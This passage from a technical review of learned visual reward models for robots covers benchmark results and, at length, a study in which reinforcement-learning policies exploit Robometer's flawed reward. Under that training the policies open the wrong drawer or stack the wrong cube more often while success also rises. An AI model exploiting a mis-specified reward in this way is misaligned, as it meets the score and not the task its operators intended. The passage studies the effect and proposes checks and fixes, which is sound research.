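The robot training raised accuracy by seven percentage points on the familiar arm but not on the new robots. On the new robots, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.900 for its starting model, a difference that could be due to chance. The GPT-6 models came close to RoboJev using fewer frames. On 80 SO-101 executions of two tasks absent from RoboJev's robot training, the GPT-6 models reached 96.3% accuracy and RoboJev reached 92.5%.

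Robometer's accuracy is low partly because a threshold of 0.5 separated successes from failures poorly. Its AUROC on the new robots was 0.818, meaning it scored the success higher in about 82% of success-failure pairs. RoboJev's probabilities were less reliable on the new robots, where the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate was 15 percentage points, up from 3 on the SO-101.

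Chen also tested RoboJev on 200 videos that people had shared online. A human reviewer could not determine the outcome of 65 of them. RoboJev judged 93.3% of the other 135 correctly, but that figure excludes the videos in which the outcome is hardest to see.

Training on failures does not reliably make a model better at judging success on an unfamiliar robot. It did help RoboJev on a familiar robot, and it improved Robometer's rankings on recordings from new universities.

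### Choosing the best attempt

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K, which measures judgments of the outcome and of progress separately. Its 1,117 videos show real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. Annotators marked when a robot achieved or lost part of the task, and software converted those events into a score over time. The benchmark has four groups of difficult cases:

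- The robot makes the right motion without the required effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- It uses the wrong object or place, skips an object, or performs steps in the wrong order.
- It achieves part of the task and later loses it.
- The camera doesn't clearly show the evidence needed to judge the task.

Liang and colleagues tested 19 specialised reward models, seven general VLMs, and Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. In 28 tasks with executions that varied in completeness, they checked whether each model gave its highest final score to the most complete execution. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in 85% of cases. Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model that grades executions from 1 to 5, did so in 75%. TOPReward chose correctly in 38%, below the 44% expected from random choice.

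The scores were also useful for selecting training data. All of the 10% of executions that Robometer scored highest were fully complete, as were 93% of RoboReward's top 10% and 87% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. In a random selection, 47% were fully complete.

The models differed more clearly on near misses. Liang and colleagues took 34 failures in which the robot moved without effect or broke a requirement, and counted how many scored at least as high as the median fully completed execution of the same task. A model that couldn't tell these failures from successes would score about half of them that high.

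| Model | Failures that scored like a success |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |

VLAC-Cut is a specialised model that divides an execution into segments of progress and regression. It learned from executions with failures and recoveries, but its final scores were no better than chance on this test. The test has only 34 failures, so differences of one or two executions between the best models mean little.

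*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found similarly strong results for the best models on a different set of 2,792 simulated and real executions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora each scored a success above a failure of the same task in about 90% of pairs. RoboReward did so in only 28% to 31%, probably because it has just five grades and often gives both executions the same one, which this test counts as an error. This poor result does not necessarily conflict with RoboReward's good result as a filter.

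### Noticing lost progress

RRM-Bench-1K also checks the direction of change from one second to the next. The progress score changed in 17,381 one-second steps and fell in 1,702 of them (9.8%), so a model that predicted falls at random would have a precision of about 10%.

Liang and colleagues either gave the general VLMs the whole video and asked for a percentage at each second, or gave them two consecutive frames and asked whether the later one was closer to the goal. The table gives results from single-camera videos.

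| Model | Correlation with time in successes | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0% | None predicted |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 4.4% | 20.9% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 23.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 24.4% | 73.6% |
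| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames | Not applicable | 35.5% | 32.6% |

No model was good at both detecting falls and avoiding false alarms. Flora-Rewarder detected almost half of the falls, but about five in six of its alarms were false. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the whole video, about three-quarters of the falls it predicted were real, but it missed three-quarters of all falls. When it saw two frames, it detected more falls but raised many more false alarms. RoboReward's score stayed the same in 73% of the steps because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

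GPT-6.1 Sol had the best Macro-F1, 0.632 with two frames. VLAC-Cut led the specialised models with 0.596. Answering "rising" every time gives 0.474, which beats half of the specialised models tested with a single camera.

In one video, a robot putting books on a shelf knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds and lost all its progress. Scores from five of the nine models in the example fell to 0.05 or below, but VLAC-Cut and another specialised model ended with higher scores than before the accident.

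Losses like this are rare in the data. About half of the 1,702 falls mark the end of a failed attempt, and 41% follow a drop or a failed release. Only 66 follow the loss of something the robot had achieved, and they come from seven executions. Robometer detected 55% of those 66, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. Seven executions are too few for a firm ranking, but they show that the best model on falls overall can still miss the most important ones.

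RoboValue tests the same weakness by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards. It averages the correlation of a model's progress estimates with rising progress in the forward half and with falling progress in the backward half, so a model whose estimates simply rise with time scores 0. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.96. The larger version of TOPReward scored 0.94 on the forward-only test but only 0.25 on this one, which suggests that its progress estimates kept rising through much of the backward half.

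Recovery from mistakes is even harder to judge. Liu, Du and colleagues recorded robots that made a mistake and then ignored it, corrected it, or tried to correct it and failed. A model passes only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage. Choosing each direction by coin toss would pass about 17% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33% of the time, and the best model, a version of Robo-Dopamine that had seen one demonstration of the task, passed 39%.

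### Wrong objects and wrong places

A cup placed neatly on the wrong plate looks more like progress than a dropped cup does. RRM-Bench-1K includes 54 falls in task progress that occur after a robot places an object in the wrong destination. General VLMs that saw the whole video detected at most 6% of these, compared with 12% to 39% of the falls after drops and failed releases. Some specialised models detected wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half. In one video, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the score to full completion after a robot put a product in the wrong basket.

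RoboValue checks whether models use the instruction by having them score the same successful video twice, once with the correct instruction and once with a changed one. For example, a video of the red cup might be paired with an instruction about the blue cup. The table shows how often models gave a higher progress score with the correct instruction.

| Model | Changed object | Changed placement | Changed action |
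|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 80.8% | 88.2% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.5% | 86.1% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Robometer | 54.3% | 71.0% | 84.8% |

All four models were worst at detecting a changed object. Robometer scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it was trained on videos paired with instructions for other tasks. The general models had this weakness even though they recognise everyday objects well. Liu, Du and colleagues suggest that models often fail to connect the object named in the instruction with the one the robot handles.

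Robo-Dopamine gave the two instructions the same score in more than half of these tests, whichever part had changed. It compares the video with a demonstration of the task, and it probably relies on that demonstration more than on the instruction.

### When the camera misses the outcome

Even a model that checks the right object can't judge the result if the view doesn't show that object. Annotators rated whether each view in RRM-Bench-1K showed enough to judge the task, and found 715 views sufficient, 374 partial and 28 insufficient. On the same executions, replacing a sufficient view with a worse one lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 models, by as much as 0.129.

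Liang and colleagues also used 22 views that showed nothing relevant to the task. Six of the seven general VLMs reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps when they had to compare two frames. None of the models in the benchmark could answer that the view was insufficient.

That result depends partly on the questions. The two-frame prompt told the model to answer "closer" or "further" even if the evidence was ambiguous. When given the whole video, the same VLMs kept their percentages almost constant, which is sensible when the view is empty. The direction test still counted this as an error because progress was changing out of sight. A general VLM might answer that the outcome wasn't visible if the prompt offered that option, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

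More cameras helped some models. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw three synchronised views instead of one, its Macro-F1 for two-frame questions rose from 0.635 to 0.727, and its F1 score for falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514. The four versions of Robo-Dopamine gained between 0.072 and 0.101 in Macro-F1. They did better with a poor main view plus two other views than with one sufficient view. These gains support the missing-information explanation that Tian and colleagues downplay, since the models improved without new training.

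The specialised models that accept several cameras treat one as the main view, and their judgments depend on which one. In a small test with 18 recordings, Liang and colleagues swapped the main camera while keeping the same set of views. All seven models changed their answers about the direction of progress more often than when they judged identical input twice.

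## What does a robot learn when it is trained against a learned visual reward?

The tests in the previous section scored a fixed set of recordings. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy, and the new policy produces different executions. If the reward model overrates one kind of failure, training makes that failure more common, even if it was too rare in the test recordings to affect the model's accuracy much. A robot can therefore get better at its task while making one mistake more often.

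### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* measured this effect with a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The robot was instructed to open the middle drawer. An execution succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed execution counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator tracks every drawer's position, so the researchers could count both outcomes without the reward model.

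The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of executions and opened the wrong drawer in another 14.1%. The researchers trained copies of it against different rewards, using 5,040 executions per training run, and tested every copy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
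|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer opened | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's probability of success | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's progress and success predictions combined | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five runs that used Robometer's reward and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five that used the simulator's reward. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. The initial policy, cabinet and training algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

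The last row of the table uses Robometer's published recipe for online learning. The robot loses one point per step, gains Robometer's progress estimate, and stops when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer executions, this stopping rule accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures. It accepted those failures sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes. Stopping early avoids further losses, so opening the wrong drawer often earned a higher total reward than opening the right one.

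The researchers then ran some of the policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's signal. The 95% interval for the gap in wrong-drawer rates runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so only the direction of the gap is clear.

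The success rate alone would have shown steady improvement in all of these experiments, even if a specific failure was becoming more common. The earlier finding by Baumli and colleagues that true performance never fell while the CLIP reward rose therefore does not rule out such failures.

### How overall accuracy hid the fault

Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. On the initial policy's 512 executions, its AUROC was 0.850, meaning that it scored the success higher in about 85% of success-failure pairs. When successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance.

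The overall figure is a weighted average of the results for the two kinds of failure:

AUROC = λ × AUROC against wrong-object failures + (1 − λ) × AUROC against other failures

Here λ is the share of the policy's failures that involved the wrong object, which was 72 of 424, or 17%. The robot made little progress in most of the other 352 failures, and Robometer separated all 352 from successes well, with an AUROC of 0.914. The weighted average AUROC is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still be 0.76.

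This nearly happened with a second initial policy, which had already had some training against learned rewards. Across executions from this policy and the policies trained from it, wrong-object failures scored higher on average than successes. The AUROC between the two was 0.372, compared with 0.813 overall.

The researchers tested whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named by rescoring stored executions with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score of every kind of execution fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", executions in which the robot had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer had evidently learned to recognise a drawer being opened, but not to check whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer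 higher than the top one, but by a smaller margin, averaging 4.91 and 4.83 on its five-point scale.

Scoring each execution under both instructions and subtracting the score for the wrong drawer made the ranking worse. The difference was higher for the success than for the wrong-object failure in only 19% of pairs.

### How training changes the frequency of each outcome

A short derivation shows why both outcomes grew. Let π₀(τ) be the initial policy's probability of producing execution τ, and let r(τ) be the reward for it. Training looks for new probabilities π(τ) with a high average reward, but methods of this type also limit how far the policy moves from where it started. One standard way to write this objective is

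Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ) / π₀(τ)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. The parameter β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a small β means strong optimisation.

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one execution to another can't improve the objective, so its derivative has the same value, k, for every execution:

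r(τ) − β log[π(τ) / π₀(τ)] − β = k

Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ) / β)

The new frequency of an execution is its old frequency times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the new frequencies add up to 1.

The next table applies the rule to outcomes that occur about as often as the drawer policy's. The scores are invented, executions with the same outcome get the same score, and β is 0.5.

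| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.564 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.465 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.843 | 45% |

The products add up to 1.872, and dividing each by this total gives the new shares. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of low-scoring failures shrinks, although the reward never gives a wrong-object failure a higher score than a success.

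When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome then becomes more likely exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all executions, which is 0.255 in the example. A failure can therefore become more likely even if it scores below a success. The next table shows the effect of changing only the score of the wrong-object failures, under weak (β = 0.5) and strong (β = 0.05) optimisation.

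| Wrong-object score | Success, weak | Wrong object, weak | Success, strong | Wrong object, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28.6% | 28.7% | 14.1% | 85.9% |
| 0.6 | 30.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| 0.4 | 32.8% | 18.1% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 35.8% | 10.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

When wrong-object failures receive a score of 0.4, every success scores higher, so a ranking test would detect no error between the two. Under weak optimisation, the rate of these failures still rises from 14% to 18.1%, and only stronger optimisation removes them. When they receive 0.7, the success rate first rises, then falls below its starting value as these failures become more common.

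*CriticHack* observed this takeover in an experiment that restricted training to choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences that steer the policy. In one run against Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 executions, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The rule should describe this type of training closely. Across 26 settings with two tasks and two reward models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes.

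The rule is only approximate when training adjusts the whole policy, because it redistributes the executions that the initial policy already produces, whereas real training also creates new behaviour. Over eight Robometer runs on the drawer task, the rule predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points, and the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. It was less accurate for some other rewards, and in one case it predicted that success would rise by 27.7 points when it actually rose by 15.5.

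Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In runs that started from the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 of the 40 rounds of training, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 at the end.

### Testing a reward before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's executions, so it can also be applied before training starts. *CriticHack* turns it into a check with four steps:

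1. Run the initial policy once on the test conditions.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Use the reward model to score all of them.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the executions they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to increase them.

On the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all executions and 0.64 for successes. The overall average is the baseline because a wrong-object failure could replace any other execution.

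Stacking needed a different comparison, between the scores for a stack with the right cube and a stack with the wrong one. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, and training could mainly shift its preference from one position to the other, so a stack with the wrong cube replaced a stack with the right one.

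Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was, when both cubes were nearly the same red. The researchers used this bias to predict the outcomes of three arrangements before training. The table shows the share of executions that stacked the wrong cube before and after three Robometer runs.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Before | After |
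|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the second position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy in the first position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in the second position, trained together | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated wrong stacks in the arrangement where training on Robometer's reward had increased them. In the third arrangement, Robometer gave low scores to stacks with the blue cube. The policy used the same position preference for both decoys, so those low scores were enough to steer it to the correct position for both.

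The check requires some knowledge of which behaviours the policy can exchange for one another, because comparing a behaviour with all executions can give the wrong prediction. With the near-red decoy in the first position, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, well above the overall average of 0.34. A user who compared them with all executions would have wrongly predicted an increase.

The check was correct in all nine studies that trained the whole policy, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. This is a good record, but the studies cover only two tasks, and several share an initial policy.

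One pass of the initial policy took 120 to 512 executions, a small fraction of a training run. A simulator can label the outcomes automatically, but on a real robot a person has to watch the videos, which is practical for a few hundred. When the researchers scored the initial policy's real-robot videos, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all executions 0.10, so the check would have given a warning there too. But someone has to think of treating wrong-object failures as a separate category. The check can't reveal a failure that nobody has labelled, or one that the initial policy never makes.

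### Rendering the scene again

If wrong-object failures get their score from the movement of an object that the instruction doesn't name, undoing that movement should remove the score. *CriticHack* undoes it in the simulator after each execution. For every frame that Robometer will receive, it restores the stored state of the scene, moves each unnamed object back to its starting position, and leaves the robot and the named object where they were in that frame. It then renders a new image. Robometer scores the new frames with the original instruction.

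When the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed. The average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The score for successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61.

Training on these scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own signal. In the stacking arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had produced 69% wrong stacks, the new policies produced none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, 10.8% of trials with the retrained drawer policies ended in wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. The two sets of policies had almost equal success rates.

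The researchers also re-rendered the frames without resetting the objects. Three stacking policies trained on those images stacked the wrong cube in 47 to 91 of 128 executions, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

The repair requires both a simulator that can save and restore the full scene, and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It needs no outcome labels or changes to the reward model. The real robot benefited only because its policies had been trained in simulation. The method also hides side effects. If a robot knocks over a glass while placing the red cup on the plate, the new images show the glass standing, so the reward doesn't discourage the accident.

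### False positives on a real robot

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues observed how false positives affected a real robot as it learned. They used Robometer and the smaller RoboReward model to improve a pretrained policy that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. An attempt ended when the reward model classified it as successful, so a false positive rewarded the robot and stopped it from continuing.

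RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot had moved an object other than the bowl. Its success signals during training included 6 true positives and 45 false positives, while Robometer's included 18 true positives and no false positives. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

The increase to 55% is surprising given that about nine in ten success signals were false. It is consistent with the reweighting rule, since real successes also scored well and could become more common along with the errors. RoboReward's progress scores for unfinished attempts may also have helped.

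False positives hurt training more in a task with two stages. The robot had to put corn in a pot and then cover the pot with a lid, and it could start the second stage only after the reward model had accepted the first. The initial policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5. The policy trained with RoboReward dropped corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%, while the policy trained with Robometer reached 70%.

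Robometer had a perfect record with the bowl but made errors on the drawers, probably because the drawers are harder to tell apart. A bowl looks different from the other things on a table, while two drawers of one cabinet differ mainly in position, so a model has to interpret the word "middle". A test with dissimilar objects can therefore overstate how well a reward model follows instructions.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

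Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested the two kinds of error separately. They trained a simulated arm to reach a target position, randomly changing some negative rewards to positive in one version and some positive rewards to negative in the other. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased.

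They explain that a false positive encourages the robot to return to a state that doesn't achieve the task. After a false negative, the robot can still learn from other successes that receive a reward, although it may learn more slowly or settle for a worse solution.

Random errors can't be the whole explanation, because they don't change which behaviour is best on average. Suppose the correct reward r is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The expected reward is p + (1 − p)r with a false-positive rate p, and (1 − q)r with a false-negative rate q. In both cases it is still higher at the goal than elsewhere, and equal error rates reduce the difference by the same amount.

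While a robot rarely succeeds, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false rewards than true ones, as with the success classifiers. A false-negative rate of the same size removes only a few true rewards. A real reward model's errors also recur in the same states, such as when an upper drawer is open, so more experience strengthens the wrong behaviour instead of averaging the errors out.

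*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Simulated reward models with different types of errors gave agents extra rewards for following instructions. False positives slowed learning significantly. They were more harmful than giving agents no reward for following instructions, which the paper treats as the extreme case of false negatives.

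When Gumbsch and colleagues rewrote the instruction for fitting a square nut on a square peg, the new version removed the few false positives but made the judge reject most of the successes it had accepted before. The policy trained with the new instruction still succeeded more often than the one trained with the old instruction. Its training also used expert demonstrations, so it didn't have to discover the goal from these rare rewards alone. The judge's error rates may also have differed on the policy's own attempts.

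A stricter threshold for success reduces false positives but increases false negatives. *VLAW* (2026) used a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to judge executions and found its direct yes-or-no answers too optimistic. The system therefore accepted an execution only when the model's probability for "yes" was above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled executions.

Raising the threshold works only if false positives score lower than most successes. On the drawer task, the 0.6 threshold accepted a larger share of wrong-object failures than of successes, and a higher threshold would not fix a reward model that scores the wrong drawer higher than the right one.

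False negatives can also ruin training if they affect nearly all successes. *CriticHack* tested a rule that set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, a substitute for rendering the scene again that seems to need less computation. The robot usually nudged another drawer even when it succeeded, so the rule would have removed the reward from 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 and wrong-object failures from 72 to 29, and the robot mostly accomplished nothing.

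### Which faults could more negative examples mend?

Negative examples could probably help correct the drawer error. *CriticHack* recommends training reward models on examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. Robometer's training already pairs videos with instructions for other tasks, and when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues left these pairs out, Kendall's τ on new recordings fell from 0.64 to 0.56. But most randomly chosen tasks differ in more than the object, as with ReWiND's mismatched videos, so these pairs may not teach a model to distinguish the middle drawer from the top one.

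The new examples would have to be balanced. If every negative example showed an open upper drawer, the model could learn that opening the upper drawer is always wrong. The same videos should also appear as positive examples, with an instruction that names the upper drawer. To counter the position preference in the stacking task, the examples should likewise show right and wrong cubes in both positions.

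*CriticHack* did not retrain Robometer on such examples. The closest evidence comes from a small success classifier for the drawer task, trained on 384 labelled executions, 91 of them successful. Many of the 384 executions came from policies trained during earlier development, including some trained against learned rewards, so the negatives could include the mistakes that such training encourages. The table compares policies trained from the second initial policy and gives changes in percentage points.

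| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Success classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer multiplied by the classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The classifier alone worked as well as the combination, so Robometer added nothing measurable. Labelled failures from the right task can evidently prevent the error. But the classifier works for only one task, and its labels came from the simulator. The result doesn't show how many examples a general model would need, or whether examples from drawer tasks would help it with cup tasks.

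Negative examples could also help with attempts that stop too early or end beside the target, like the corn near the pot, because the difference is visible in the final image. To keep such a failure from becoming more frequent under weak optimisation, the extra examples would have to lower its score below the average score of the other executions. In the worked example, the wrong-object score would have to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.2.

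More examples can't teach a reward model to detect something its inputs don't show. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer doesn't directly measure contact force or grasp stability, and that it may miss important events in very long tasks because it processes only a sample of the frames. If a plug looks the same whether or not it has clicked into place, more positive and negative examples won't help the model distinguish the two cases. It would need another camera view or a touch sensor.

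They also warn that many real failures are rare or specific to one task, so even a large collection will miss some. Retraining on the policy's own executions, as VICE does, can add new failures as they appear. But the reward model being trained can't be trusted to label the execution that opened the wrong drawer as a failure, so someone or something else still has to label it.
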